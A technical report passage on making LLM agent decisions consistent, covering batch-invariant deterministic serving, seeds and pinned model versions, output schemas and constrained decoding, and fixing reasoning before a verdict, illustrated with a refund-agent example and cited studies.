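*Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* (Cui and Alexander, 2026) tested a task closer to office work. Six models wrote code to analyze public appointments in the Canadian province of New Brunswick. The code had to combine 12 annual files, identify reappointments and test whether the reappointment rate was related to the number of appointments. The researchers ran each model ten times at each of four temperatures, both with a single prompt and with the task split into five prompts, for a total of 480 runs. One model did not accept a temperature setting, which left 100 runs at temperature zero.

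Even at temperature zero, some runs led to different conclusions. Most of the 480 runs found no significant relationship, as a human analyst had, but a few single-prompt runs produced results that a reader could take as significant. The estimates formed clusters, which Cui and Alexander attribute to data preparation choices, such as how to order tied records and whether to keep those with no department. The instructions left these choices open, which probably made near ties between options more common because nothing in the prompt favored one over another. The study's results cannot show how much of the variation came from batching, but more precise instructions might have removed some of it whatever the cause.

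### Deterministic serving and its cost

Batch-invariant kernels are slower because they cannot split the work in whatever way best suits the current batch. For the part of the model that uses earlier text, Thinking Machines Lab fixed the size of each portion, so 1,000 items are always split into three groups of 256 and one of 232. In a speed test with the smaller model Qwen3-8B, generating 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds on an ordinary server. It took 55 seconds with the first deterministic version and 42 seconds with an improved one, 62% longer than on the ordinary server.

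vLLM and SGLang, two widely used open-source programs for running models, now have deterministic modes. Both are off by default. vLLM's *Batch Invariance* still labels the feature as beta and warns that it may reduce performance. It supports recent Nvidia chips and some from AMD and Intel, and the developers have tested it on several dozen models. In LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025), SGLang's developers report an average slowdown of 34%. In their tests of 50 trials each, the ordinary mode produced up to 18 different outputs and the deterministic mode always one. They recommended it mainly for debugging and reproducibility.

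The slowdown can be much greater on larger models that run on several GPUs. Xin and colleagues found that the two programs' deterministic modes took 1.67 to 10.3 times the normal time per token, although the highest figures came from overloaded servers with growing queues. On the mathematics problems at the two lighter loads, SGLang's mode took roughly 1.4 to 1.9 times as long as ordinary serving.

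Making one customer's request deterministic can also slow down other customers' requests. In a test in *LLM-42* (2026), only one of the 11 requests a server was handling had to be deterministic, but the whole batch had to use the slower kernels, and the server's throughput fell by 56%.

Several research systems try to avoid this cost:

- *LLM-42* writes with the fast kernels, then recomputes the tokens in a fixed order and backs up wherever the two disagree.
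- *MarginGate* (2026) makes the same check only where the leading tokens have similar scores, since a rounding error is unlikely to change any others.
- *CoRun* (2026) keeps ordinary kernels for most operations and pads batches to a constant shape, because many of these kernels give the same result wherever a request sits in a batch of that shape.
- *Detent* keeps the fast kernels that are already batch-invariant and stops the server from switching between them as the batch changes. It takes only 1.04 to 1.17 times the normal time per token.

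If *Detent*'s figures hold in everyday use, cost will no longer be a strong argument against deterministic serving. But *Detent*'s outputs match only while the model, hardware arrangement and settings stay the same. According to *DeepSeek V4 Infra* (2026), the Chinese company DeepSeek has gone further by building batch-invariant kernels into the system for its V4 model.

Customers of a hosted model cannot choose its kernels, and the large providers do not promise fully deterministic outputs. OpenAI's *Reproducible outputs with the seed parameter* describes how to get "mostly deterministic" outputs. Microsoft's *Reproducible output* warns that some variation is common even when the seed and the reported server configuration match. Customers also cannot set a temperature of zero on GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol, according to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*.

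### Repeating a text, a decision or a judgment

Engineers use "deterministic" and "consistent" for three different properties. *Bitwise repeatability* means that the same request produces exactly the same output. An agent without it can still make the *same decision on the same input*, as the Qwen model did on most of the problems where the wording of its output changed. Making the *same decision on a reworded input* is harder because the agent has to treat two descriptions of the same facts alike.

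Sensitivity to rewording matters most for fairness between customers. Two people with the same complaint almost never write the same message, so a server that always gives the same answer to identical text does little to make their treatment fair. Such a server is more useful to an engineer who wants to replay a failed run or an auditor who wants to check one.

Greedy decoding can even make the problem worse. Suppose the refund agent writes its verdict as a single token. For one customer's message, the probabilities are the earlier 0.55 for approve, 0.35 for deny and 0.10 for escalate. Another customer describes the same facts differently, and the probabilities become 0.42, 0.48 and 0.10. At a temperature of 1, the two customers get the same verdict 41% of the time:

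0.55 × 0.42 + 0.35 × 0.48 + 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.409

With greedy decoding, the agent always approves the first request and always denies the second. It would have approved both if approval had remained more likely than denial in both versions. An engineer can find such reversals only by testing several phrasings of each case.

Other changes to a prompt can have large effects too. *How Repeated Runs Expose Instability Hidden by a Single Demo* cites a 2025 test of GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 in which researchers changed only the worked examples in the prompt. Scores differed by up to 12 points between the best and worst of eight evaluations. Because the test varied only the examples, it gives only a rough idea of how much rewording a customer's request would matter.

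### Seeds, pinned versions and stored decisions

| Measure | Identical text | Same decision on the same input | Same decision on a reworded input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed seed, ordinary server | Not guaranteed | More likely | Not guaranteed |
| Fixed seed, deterministic server | Yes, until the deployment changes | Yes, until the deployment changes | Not guaranteed |
| Pinned model version | Not guaranteed | Prevents changes due to a new model | Not guaranteed |
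| Stored decision | Yes, for the stored record | Yes | Only if the system recognizes the case |

A *seed* is a number that determines the sequence of random draws. With the same seed and the same probabilities, the software draws the same tokens even at a temperature above zero. The seed does not fix the probabilities, though, so it gives repeatable outputs reliably only on a deterministic server. SGLang's *Deterministic Inference* gives a default seed of 42 for its deterministic mode and explains that different seeds produce different but repeatable answers. Even in this mode, Xin and colleagues found that seeded outputs changed in all 20 tests where another request in the batch used greedy decoding or top-p.

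The choice of seed is also unrelated to which verdict is best. In the refund example, 35% of samples deny the request. If seed 42 produces a denial, the agent will deny that request every time, even though approval is more likely.

A *pinned version* is a model name that always refers to the same trained parameters. Without one, an agent's decisions can change suddenly when the provider updates the model. According to OpenAI's *Changelog*, the company updated the model behind the name "chat-latest" on November 24, 2026, and plans to do so regularly. It recommends its GPT-6.2 models for production use instead. A provider can still change the hardware or software that runs a pinned model, or retire the model. OpenAI returns a code with an answer, called the *system fingerprint*, which changes when the company updates the model or its numerical configuration. Developers can use it to notice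 such a change but not to prevent it.

With a *stored decision*, the company saves the verdict and returns it when the same case comes up again, without running the model again, even if it has since changed models. If the system recognizes cases by comparing the text of the message, a customer who rewords a denied request gets a new decision. Matching on the order number and type of claim prevents this, but the company then needs a rule for reopening a case when the customer supplies new evidence or the policy changes. Storing decisions also doesn't make them consistent between customers.

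None of these measures makes a decision correct. In the GSM8K tests with the Qwen model, SGLang's deterministic mode produced exactly the same text at all three loads. It scored 93.63%, so it got the same 84 problems wrong each time. Cui and Alexander saw a more extreme case with Gemini Flash 3. The model produced working code on every run when given the whole task in one prompt. When they split the task into five prompts, all 40 runs, across every temperature, failed at the second step because the code handled a file path incorrectly.

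## Output schemas: restricting what the model may answer

An output schema restricts which answers the model can give by fixing their fields, data types and permitted values. Temperature and deterministic serving instead affect how the software picks among the possible answers. For the refund agent, a schema might require a single field, "verdict", with the value "approve", "deny" or "escalate". Schemas also work on hosted models that no longer accept a temperature setting. They make the format uniform and stop the agent from inventing actions, but the model still draws its verdict from the permitted values, so the verdict can vary between runs. A badly chosen set of permitted values can make decisions less consistent.

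### How constrained decoding works

Engineers usually write schemas for JSON, a text format that stores values under named fields. The strictest way to apply a schema is *constrained decoding*, which blocks every token that would break it:

1. Before the model writes anything, the software compiles the schema into a *grammar*, a set of rules that defines every valid answer.
2. At each position, a parser checks the text so far against the grammar and lists the tokens that could still lead to a valid answer.
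3. The software sets the probability of every other token to zero.
4. It divides the remaining probabilities by their sum, so that they add up to 1 again, and draws the next token.

Suppose the refund agent has written the field name and must now write the value. The model gives "approve" a probability of 0.50, "deny" 0.30, "escalate" 0.05 and other tokens, such as "partial", 0.15 in total. The software blocks those other tokens and divides the three remaining probabilities by their sum, 0.85, which gives 0.59, 0.35 and 0.06.

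Parsing is harder than this in practice because, as *Flexible and Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding* (2025) explains, a model's tokens do not match a grammar's symbols. The model might write "escalate" as two tokens, or use one token for both the end of a word and the closing quotation mark. The software also needs the model's probabilities at every step. *Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning* (2023) points out that customers of hosted models lack access to these, so the provider has to enforce the schema.

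Two looser methods give no such guarantee. An engineer can simply ask for JSON in the prompt, which makes valid answers more likely but blocks nothing. In tests of open-weight models by Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, constrained decoding raised the share of valid outputs from 55.7% to 92.2%. (An answer can still be invalid if it reaches its length limit halfway through.)

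The other method is to check the finished answer and retry if it is invalid. JSON Schema's *dottxt case study*, about a company that develops constrained decoding, warns that retries add cost and delay and may never succeed, but they add little of either when failures are rare. The logic system in *Prove What You Can* (2026) uses a provider's JSON setting where one exists, then checks each response. Only 34 of 4,085 responses needed a second attempt.

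### Which variation disappears

A schema removes differences in wording and layout, such as "Approved." in one run and "I would refund this customer" in the next. It also prevents missing fields and actions that the company's software does not support, and it reduces the variation in tool arguments described earlier, for example by allowing only one format for a date field.

Some runs that seem inconsistent have only a format problem. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) repeatedly asked language models to judge other models' answers. In a pilot without an enforced schema, the software could read only about 76% of one judge's verdicts, partly because the researchers had given that judge very little room for reasoning. With a schema, at least 99.8% of each judge's verdicts were valid.

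A model restricted by a schema still has to choose among the valid answers. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026) tested 21 models on extracting information from text, images and audio. Every model produced valid JSON more than 84% of the time, but none got more than 80.4% of the values right. When providers enforced the schema for three models, the share of correct values changed by only −0.7 to +3.3 percentage points.

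*When JSON Is Not Enough* (2026) found much the same with agents that take orders. Enforcing a schema changed the share of correctly understood orders from 83.0% to 81.3% for gpt-oss-120b and from 31.7% to 36.0% for Llama 3.1 8B, and neither change was statistically significant. The schema did reduce the share of orders that Llama unsafely accepted, from 13.3% to 8.3%. A schema can require the quantity to be a whole number, but it can't ensure that the number is the one the customer asked for. The paper therefore recommends that a separate program check each order against the business rules before anything executes it.

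The most direct test of consistency would be to run the same agent many times with and without a schema and compare how often its decisions agree. No published study appears to have done this. *The Paradox of Robustness* (2026) comes closest. It had eight models make approve-or-deny decisions in nine scenarios, 20 times each at a temperature of 0.7, both in free text and under a JSON schema. But it measured how far an emotional story shifted the decisions (under one point in both formats), not whether the repeats agreed.

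There is better evidence on how much variation remains when a system can return only fixed verdicts. *Decision models* are built for this and return a probability for each permitted label. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) ran one of them, Jev, five times on a set of graded chemistry answers. Jev changed its verdict at least once on about 3% of the items, all of which had an average probability within 0.1 of 0.5. In *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026), four decision models reproduced all 50 of their decisions and a fifth reproduced 96%. Rewording had more effect. In *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026), Jev changed no decisions across 96 repeated requests but changed four across 48 paraphrases. None of these tests included a free-text version of the same model for comparison, so they cannot show how much of the consistency came from the fixed labels.

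### When the right answer is not on the list

Suppose the refund agent answers one request in free text. It approves with probability 0.30, denies with probability 0.25 and writes "I need more information" with probability 0.45. The company then adds a schema that permits only "approve" and "deny". The software blocks the third answer and rescales the probabilities of the other two to 0.30 ÷ 0.55 ≈ 0.55 and 0.25 ÷ 0.55 ≈ 0.45.

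| | Approve | Deny | Ask for information | Two runs agree | One approves, the other denies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free text | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.45 | 36% | 15% |
| Schema with two values | 0.55 | 0.45 | – | 50% | 50% |
| Schema with "insufficient information" added | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.45 | 36% | 15% |

A schema with two values raises the agreement between runs from 36% to 50%, but it also raises the chance that two customers with this same request get opposite verdicts, from 15% to 50%. The agent's most frequent answer was a request for more information, and the schema replaces it with a nearly random choice between the two verdicts.

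Adding the value "insufficient information" restores the original probabilities. Under greedy decoding, the limit of low temperature, it also makes the agent always ask for more information about this request instead of always approving it. The example assumes that the model's probabilities stay the same when the list of values changes. In practice, a model that sees a new option in its instructions may use it too often or too rarely, so an engineer has to test the new list.

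The same problem arises with any schema that has no option outside the expected answers. BoundaryML's *structured outputs create false confidence* gives the example of an app that reads receipts. If a user uploads a picture of an elephant, the schema gives the model no way to indicate that the picture isn't a receipt. In one condition of *AgentFairBench* (2026), a test for discrimination by agents, the schema has a separate yes-or-no field for requesting more information. The action field is still mandatory, so a company using this design would have to check the request field before acting.

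If the right answer is on the list, blocking the others should help. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, prove this for a fixed prompt, output format and line of reasoning. For a one-token answer, their result is

accuracy with the schema = P(correct answer) ÷ P(all permitted answers)

Since the denominator is at most 1, accuracy can't fall as long as the schema permits the correct answer. If approval is right in the example, accuracy rises from 30% to 55%. But if the right response is to ask for more information, which the schema doesn't allow, accuracy falls from 45% to zero.

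In experiments on puzzles and mathematics problems, restricting the answer to a list of permitted values, for example one of four letters, helped more consistently than enforcing the format alone, with gains of up to 17.4%. So it is worth keeping this list as short as possible, provided it covers every case the agent may meet.

### How masking distorts the probabilities

If each verdict is a single token, rescaling preserves the relative probabilities of the permitted verdicts. If a verdict takes several tokens, those relative probabilities can change, because the software checks only whether the text so far can become a valid answer, not how likely the model is to complete it as one.

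Suppose the schema permits only "approve" and "deny". Without the schema, the model starts its answer with "approve" 90% of the time, and nine in ten of those answers then add a condition, such as "if the customer returns the item". The other 10% of the time, it answers only "deny".

| Answer in free text | Probability | Valid? | Share of valid answers | Probability under constrained decoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
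| Approve with a condition | 0.81 | No | – | 0 |
| Approve | 0.09 | Yes | 0.47 | 0.9 |
| Deny | 0.10 | Yes | 0.53 | 0.1 |

The valid answers have a total probability of 0.19, and "approve" accounts for 0.09 of that, or 47%. But constrained decoding permits both openings, so it draws "approve" with its original probability of 0.9 and only then blocks the condition. The agent now approves 90% of these requests unconditionally, compared with 9% in free text.

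Park, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Grammar-Aligned Decoding*, showed this distortion in a real model. They asked Mixtral 8x7B for a string of zeros and ones ending in 1, and without a constraint it produced one about 90% of the time. They then added a grammar that permitted only 00000 and the 16 five-digit strings that start with 1. The share that ended in 1 fell to 30%, because whenever the model started with 0, the grammar forced it to complete 00000.

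To keep the original proportions, the software would have to weight each token by

probability of the token × probability that the text after it turns out valid

Park and colleagues call the second factor *expected future grammaticality*. In the refund example it is 0.1 for "approve" and 1 for "deny", which gives the weights 0.09 and 0.10. Ordinary constrained decoding treats it as 1 for every permitted token. Calculating it exactly would mean considering every possible continuation, which is impractical for long answers, so researchers have proposed several ways around it:

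- **Rejection sampling** draws whole answers without a constraint until one is valid. It is exact, but takes more than five draws on average in the refund example and far more with a strict grammar.
- **ASAp**, the method of Park and colleagues, starts with ordinary constrained decoding and records how much probability it has to block after each opening. It then lowers the weight of that opening in later samples. In the refund example, one sample that starts with "approve" is enough to correct the weights. *Approximately Aligned Decoding* (2024) notes that ASAp becomes slow when there are many possible errors, because it has to encounter each one first.
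- **CARS**, from *Constrained Adaptive Rejection Sampling* (2025), keeps a similar record but uses it to speed up rejection sampling, so even its early samples have the right proportions.
- **SHIM**, by Özgü, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Parser Already Knows*, trains a small model once per grammar to estimate the missing factor from the parser's state.
- **GrammarRL**, from *GrammarRL* (2026), trains the language model itself while the grammar is active.

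SHIM seems the most practical of these for a busy service. On logic formulas and database queries, its full version came four to five times closer to the correct distribution than ordinary constrained decoding, by a standard measure of the difference between distributions. It took at most 1.25 times as long, while ASAp took up to 20 times as long.

An engineer who wants consistent decisions may not want the correction, though. In the refund example, it would lower the agreement between two runs from 82% to 50%. With or without the correction, the schema excludes the model's most common answer, a conditional approval, so adding a value for it is again the better fix.

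### Do schemas make models reason worse?

The dispute began with *Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024), which compared free text with JSON and other formats on five models. On the school mathematics problems in GSM8K, asking for JSON with specified fields lowered the accuracy of Llama 3 8B from 75.1% to 48.9%, while Gemini 1.5 Flash stayed at about 89%. Claude 3 Haiku fell from 86.5% to 23.4%, but 60% of its JSON answers to these problems contained errors that stopped software from reading them. On classification tasks, where the model picks from a list, JSON often did as well as free text or better. Tam and colleagues concluded that strict formats harm reasoning but can help classification.

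Kurt, in *Say What You Mean*, replied on behalf of .txt, the company in the JSON Schema case study, that the prompts for the two conditions differed. One JSON prompt told the model to "use the tool" without naming a tool or mentioning JSON. With better prompts, Llama 3 8B did slightly better with a schema on all three reasoning tasks. For example, it scored 77% with a schema and 73% without one on joining the last letters of four names. Castillo (2024), in *Structured outputs can hurt the performance of LLMs*, confirmed this for Llama, but found that GPT-4o-mini still did worse with a schema on Shuffled Objects, which involves tracking a series of swaps. Its accuracy fell from 95.1% to 89.8% with no worked examples in the prompt, and from 92.7% to 65.9% with three.

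Part of this disagreement came from measuring two different things. Tam and colleagues compared JSON with free text. Castillo noticed that on two of the three tasks, Kurt asked for JSON in both conditions and enforced it in only one condition. On those tasks, Kurt's comparison measured the effect of blocking tokens but not the effect of asking for the format.

Lee and colleagues tested six open-weight models on mathematics, science and logic questions. Asking for a format lowered accuracy by 3.9 points on average, and enforcing it lowered accuracy by another 1.6. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) found instead that enforcing a format did more harm than asking for it. Asking for JSON changed accuracy by between −5.7 and +3.4 points, while enforcing it lowered accuracy by 1.2 points on Qwen3-8B, 4.4 on gpt-oss-20b and 25.3 on Llama 3.1 8B.

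A loss of 25 points from enforcement is compatible with the proof by Nguyen and colleagues because the proof holds the reasoning fixed. If the model reasons inside the JSON, the grammar also blocks tokens in the reasoning, which can help or hurt. The proof also counts an unconstrained answer as wrong if it breaks the format, even when a person could read it. When Nguyen and colleagues tested eleven open-weight models with the same prompt and format in both conditions, constrained decoding matched or beat unconstrained decoding. They too found that some models did worse when reasoning inside JSON than when reasoning freely.

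Newer commercial models show little loss with short schemas. In the tests by Lee and colleagues, Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano did about as well with JSON as without it, or better. But Fan (2026), in *Capacity, Not Format*, found a very large loss for Claude Haiku 4.5 on hard mathematics problems:

| Source | Model | Task | Free text | JSON |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | Qwen3-32B | Competition mathematics | 84.4% | 71.7% |
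| Lee and colleagues | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Competition mathematics | 91.8% | 94.8% |
| Fan | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Hardest competition mathematics | 88.7% | 52.5% |
| Fan | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Hardest competition mathematics | 89.3% | 88.7% |
| Fan | Claude Opus 4.7 | AIME, a harder contest | 96.2% | 91.0% |

The schemas probably explain the difference between the two results for Haiku. Lee and colleagues asked for two fields, the reasoning and the answer. Fan's instructions ran to 1,774 characters and asked for the model's understanding of the problem, the known values, the approach, a check of each step and the answer. Haiku often ran out of tokens before it finished. When Fan asked for the same content in ordinary prose, Haiku's accuracy was 80.7%, so most of the loss came from the format, not the longer instructions. Opus 4.7's loss was seven problems out of 133, too few to say much about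 the strongest models.

A refund verdict is closer to classification than to competition mathematics, and in classification the effect of a constraint on accuracy depends mainly on the size of the model. *LLMs Are Already Confidence-Aware Zero-Shot Classifiers* (2026) compared constrained and unconstrained answers on five classification tasks. When the very small Llama 3.2 1B sorted bank customers' questions into 77 categories, the constraint changed 11.6% of its answers from right to wrong and 1.7% from wrong to right. For Gemma 4 31B, neither figure exceeded 0.05% on any task. A company with a recent, fairly large model and a short schema can expect little loss of accuracy. With a small model or a long schema, it should compare accuracy with and without the constraint on its own cases.

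### Why the reasoning field should come first

A model writes from left to right, so each field can depend only on what comes before it. If the verdict comes first, the explanation that follows can justify it but not change it. Tam and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 Turbo, in OpenAI's JSON mode, put the answer before the reasoning in every response on the last-letter task. The model was in effect answering without reasoning, which explains much of its poor result on that task.

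Leaving out the reasoning can be just as harmful. Fan tested GPT-4o-mini on the hard mathematics problems with forced function calling, which requires the model to reply with a tool call. The model usually wrote only the tool's arguments, and its accuracy was 10%, compared with 60% in free text. When the tool was optional, the model used it on eight of 100 problems, and its accuracy was 57%.

The simplest remedy is to put a free-text reasoning field before the verdict. *Prove What You Can* does this for every verdict in its schema, and its system was about as accurate as ordinary chain of thought or slightly better. Engineers should also check the order of the fields in the raw output, because the model may still put the verdict first if they rely on a prompt or a JSON mode that does not enforce the order.

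Alternatively, the model can reason outside the schema. Lee and colleagues had models answer freely, then convert the answer to the required format in a second call. This significantly improved accuracy in 42 of 72 comparisons and worsened it in two, but used roughly twice as many tokens. Models that reason before they answer get a similar benefit in a single call. Nguyen and colleagues also tested a method that applies the grammar only when the model reaches its final answer, which added fewer than 15 tokens.

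Even when the reasoning comes first, the verdict may not follow from it. In *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 had to judge whether a response met a criterion. It explained that the response failed, then set the field for meeting the criterion to "true". The JSON was still valid. The next section covers whether writing the reasoning first also makes repeated decisions agree more often.

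### Strict tool calls and structured outputs

Providers now offer two main ways to constrain a model's output. *Structured outputs* apply a schema to the model's answer. *Strict tool calls* apply one to a tool's arguments, so a refund tool might accept only an order number and an amount. OpenAI also lets developers using its GPT-5 models supply a grammar for a tool's input, which is useful for formats that do not fit into JSON fields, such as database queries.

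To get a decision in a fixed format, developers have often defined a tool such as "record_verdict" and required the model to call it. According to Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5*, that model no longer allows this. A request that forces it to call a particular tool, or any tool, returns an error, as it does on Claude Fable 5.1. Developers can instead use structured outputs, or make the tool strict and let the model decide whether to call it. Anthropic advises them to explain in the prompt when the tool applies.

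An optional tool can add inconsistency because the model must also decide whether to call it, and some runs may end with a text reply and no recorded verdict. Structured outputs avoid this, so they suit an agent whose last step is always a verdict. Opus 5.5 can also think before it writes the JSON, since thinking is always on. This should make a collapse like GPT-4o-mini's under forced calling less likely.

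Engineers should test whether the provider enforces the schema. *Agreement Without Alignment* tested this by requesting outputs that contradicted the schema. Anthropic's and OpenAI's settings produced valid output on all 20 ordinary requests and all 20 batch requests, which providers process later in bulk. One Google setting also worked on both, but another worked on all 20 ordinary requests and none of the 20 batch requests, a failure that a test using only ordinary requests would have missed.

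A schema also does not guarantee a verdict. If the safety filters on Opus 5.5 decline a request, the response has a normal success code and a field marking it as a refusal. Software that checks only the success code could treat the refusal as a completed decision, so it should check for refusals before reading the verdict and send those cases to a person.

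## Chain-of-thought anchoring: fixing the reasoning before the decision

An agent whose answers fit a schema can still approve a refund on one run and deny it on the next. Chain-of-thought anchoring addresses this inconsistency by making the verdict depend on text that comes before it, which can be the model's own reasoning, a list of criteria or a plan. If the model writes new reasoning on every run, its verdicts can vary as much as if it had answered without reasoning first. Using the same criteria on every run can remove some of this variation, but any mistake in them then affects every run.

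### Four forms and an unsettled name

A *chain of thought* is the reasoning text a model writes before its answer. Engineers can fix more or less of it:

- **Free reasoning:** The model writes any reasoning it likes and then the verdict. The engineer fixes only the order.
- **A checklist or decision rule:** The model answers the same questions about every request, such as whether the customer bought the item in the last 30 days, and a rule turns the answers into a verdict.
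- **Worked precedents:** The prompt contains past requests, each with its reasoning and the correct verdict, for the model to follow.
- **A stored plan:** The agent reuses the steps of an earlier successful run, such as looking up the order, checking the policy and then deciding.

"Chain-of-thought anchoring" is a descriptive label for these techniques. No published method appears to have this name, and similar phrases mean other things. Anchoring usually refers to a bias in which an arbitrary number pulls later estimates toward it, and *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) traces this bias inside language models. In *Anchored Diffusion Language Model* (2025), "Anchored Chain-of-Thought" is a training method that inserts special tokens before the reasoning. The nearest established term is "thought anchors", which Bogdan, Macar and colleagues use in *Thought Anchors* (2025)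 for sentences with an outsized influence on the rest of the reasoning.

### Where the variation goes

Suppose the refund agent can only approve or deny a certain request, and approves it on 60% of runs. If approval counts as 1 and denial as 0, the variance of the verdict is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. The probability that two runs disagree is twice the variance, or 48%.

The *law of total variance* splits the variance into two parts. If Y is the verdict and C is the chain of thought, then

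Var(Y) = E[Var(Y | C)] + Var(E[Y | C])

E[Var(Y | C)] is the average variation between runs that share the same chain. Var(E[Y | C]) is the variation between chains, which is large if some chains usually lead to approval and others to denial.

Now let the agent reason before it decides. Of the chains it might write, 60% lead to approval with probability 0.98 and 40% with probability 0.03. The overall approval rate is still 0.6 × 0.98 + 0.4 × 0.03 = 0.60, and the two parts of the variance are:

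- **Given a chain:** 0.6 × (0.98 × 0.02) + 0.4 × (0.03 × 0.97) ≈ 0.023
- **Between chains:** 0.6 × (0.98 − 0.60)² + 0.4 × (0.03 − 0.60)² ≈ 0.217

They add up to 0.24, the same as before. Free reasoning has only moved the randomness from the verdict to the chain of thought. The verdict is almost certain once the agent has written its reasoning, but the reasoning varies randomly between runs, so greedy decoding of the verdict alone leaves runs inconsistent.

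Consistency improves if the engineer holds the chain fixed, or if the reasoning makes one answer much more likely:

| Method | Runs that approve | Variance | Two runs agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | 60% | 0.24 | 52% |
| Free reasoning | 60% | 0.24 | 52% |
| The same approving chain every time | 98% | 0.02 | 96% |
| The same denying chain every time | 3% | 0.03 | 94% |
| Criteria that make 95% of chains favor approval | 93% | 0.06 | 87% |

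A fixed chain of thought makes the agent consistent even if the chain's conclusion is wrong. Reasoning about one customer's order also rarely fits another's, and reusing it for an identical request achieves little more than storing the decision. Engineers therefore usually fix only what requests have in common, such as the criteria or the steps.

Even when the reasoning isn't fixed in advance, it can make one answer more likely, especially on problems with a definite answer, because many different chains lead to it. A borderline refund has reasonable arguments on both sides, so different chains may lead to different decisions. Results can vary widely even on standard benchmarks. In *ReasonBENCH* (2025), the results of different reasoning strategies overlapped so much over 30 runs that comparing one run of each could reverse their ranking.

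### Which sentences settle the answer

Researchers can find where chains of thought diverge by *resampling*. They cut a chain at some point, let the model continue from there many times, and count the answers. If the answers vary when the cut comes just before a sentence but agree when it comes just after, that sentence determined the outcome.

In *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) measured how each token in GPT-3.5's responses affected the final answer. At each position, they tried the alternative tokens that had a probability of at least 5% and sampled 30 continuations from each. One HotpotQA question depended on identifying an American actress born on June 19, 1972. Until the 34th token, the most likely final answer was the correct one, Robin Tunney. Then the model named Mia Sara, who was born on that day in 1967, and almost all continuations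 ended with her name. Using a statistical test, the researchers found at least one such abrupt change in 32% of the HotpotQA answers and in 63% of the answers on a task that involved joining the last letters of names, but in none on a simple coin-flip task.

Bogdan and colleagues resampled sentences from a reasoning model, DeepSeek R1-Distill Qwen-14B. They used ten maths problems that the model solved 25–75% of the time, and drew 100 continuations with and without each sentence. Sentences that set out a plan or reversed an earlier step changed the final answer more than sentences that recalled facts or did calculations. A cruder method, which stops the model after each sentence and forces an answer, had made the calculations look most important. But a calculation can be necessary for the answer and still be predictable once the plan is set. An engineer who wants consistent answers should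 therefore fix the plan first.

In *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning*, Bachmann, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tracked how the chance of a correct answer changed as a chain of thought grew, using 128 continuations from each point. On AIME problems, the chance rose steadily in only 15–45% of successful chains, depending on the model. In the rest, it fell at times, often because the model had started on an approach that didn't work. The researchers also gave weaker models the opening of a stronger model's chain. As little as 20% of that chain let them solve problems they had previously failed, so reasoning prepared in advance can steer a different model.

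In newer reasoning models, one sentence often seems to decide the answer. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) stopped three models after each sentence of reasoning and made them answer. For gpt-oss-20b, the largest rise in confidence from a single sentence was typically 4.6 times the second-largest. It came 43–68% of the way through the chain, depending on the task, while for Gemma 4 26B it often came after only 13–23%. When the researchers changed 20% of the numbers in gpt-oss-20b's reasoning, the answer stayed the same in 61% of runs if the changes came before the deciding sentence and in 95% if they came after it. They studied only chains that had greatly raised the model's confidence, so these figures do not describe questions on which it stays unsure.

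On such questions, the answer may still vary when most of the chain is fixed. In *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency*, Iwase, Ichihara and colleagues (2026) took problems that the model had sometimes answered correctly and sometimes incorrectly, kept the first three-quarters of each chain, and had the model regenerate the rest. On a set of hard science problems, gpt-oss-120b repeated its original answer 66% of the time when that answer was right and 22% when it was wrong. On AIME problems, the figures were 96% and 62%.

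The experiment closest to a business decision is in *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025), where Qwen3-8B had to decide whether to interview a candidate for an IT job. The experiment used eight prompts on which the model's answers varied, with an average of 46% in favor. Sentences in its reasoning that called the candidate overqualified strongly pushed the model toward "no", and sentences about skills unrelated to the job often did too. In effect, whether overqualification counted against a candidate could change from run to run. The employer could settle this for all candidates with a line in the instructions.

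### Clear instructions and fixed procedures

Yagubyan's tests of office tasks also link inconsistency to vague instructions. Four of the 19 tasks were deliberately vague, such as "Help me prepare for my meetings tomorrow". The others were specific, such as scheduling a 30-minute design review with Bob for 2pm on March 2. Average argument consistency fell from 0.72 on the specific tasks to 0.52 on the vague ones, and tool-sequence similarity fell from 0.89 to 0.79. Yagubyan concludes that ambiguity affects consistency more than the choice of model does, so engineers should clarify a task before they switch models.

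The comparison with model choice is weaker than it sounds because Yagubyan reports the two effects on different scales. On the same scale, ambiguity and model choice each account for roughly 8% of the variation in argument consistency, although only the effect of ambiguity was statistically significant. The study also used different tasks for the vague and specific conditions instead of rewording the same ones. Clarifying the instructions is still a sensible first step because it takes little effort.

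Dhage (2026), in *Harness Engineering for Predictable Agentic Systems*, tested a fixed procedure. Two open-weight models calculated expected losses on a set of loans and classified the clauses of a contract, 100 times each. In one condition, the software made the agent follow a fixed series of steps and permitted one tool per step. In another, the agent also had to submit a plan that matched those steps before it could use any tool. The table gives the share of runs whose full record exactly matched the most common record.

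| Task and model | No constraints | Fixed steps | Fixed steps and checked plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loans, Qwen-2.5-7B | 91% | 93% | 98% |
| Contract, Qwen-2.5-7B | 79% | 68% | 100% |
| Loans, Gemma-3-27B | 42% | 55% | 100% |
| Contract, Gemma-3-27B | 56% | 38% | 100% |

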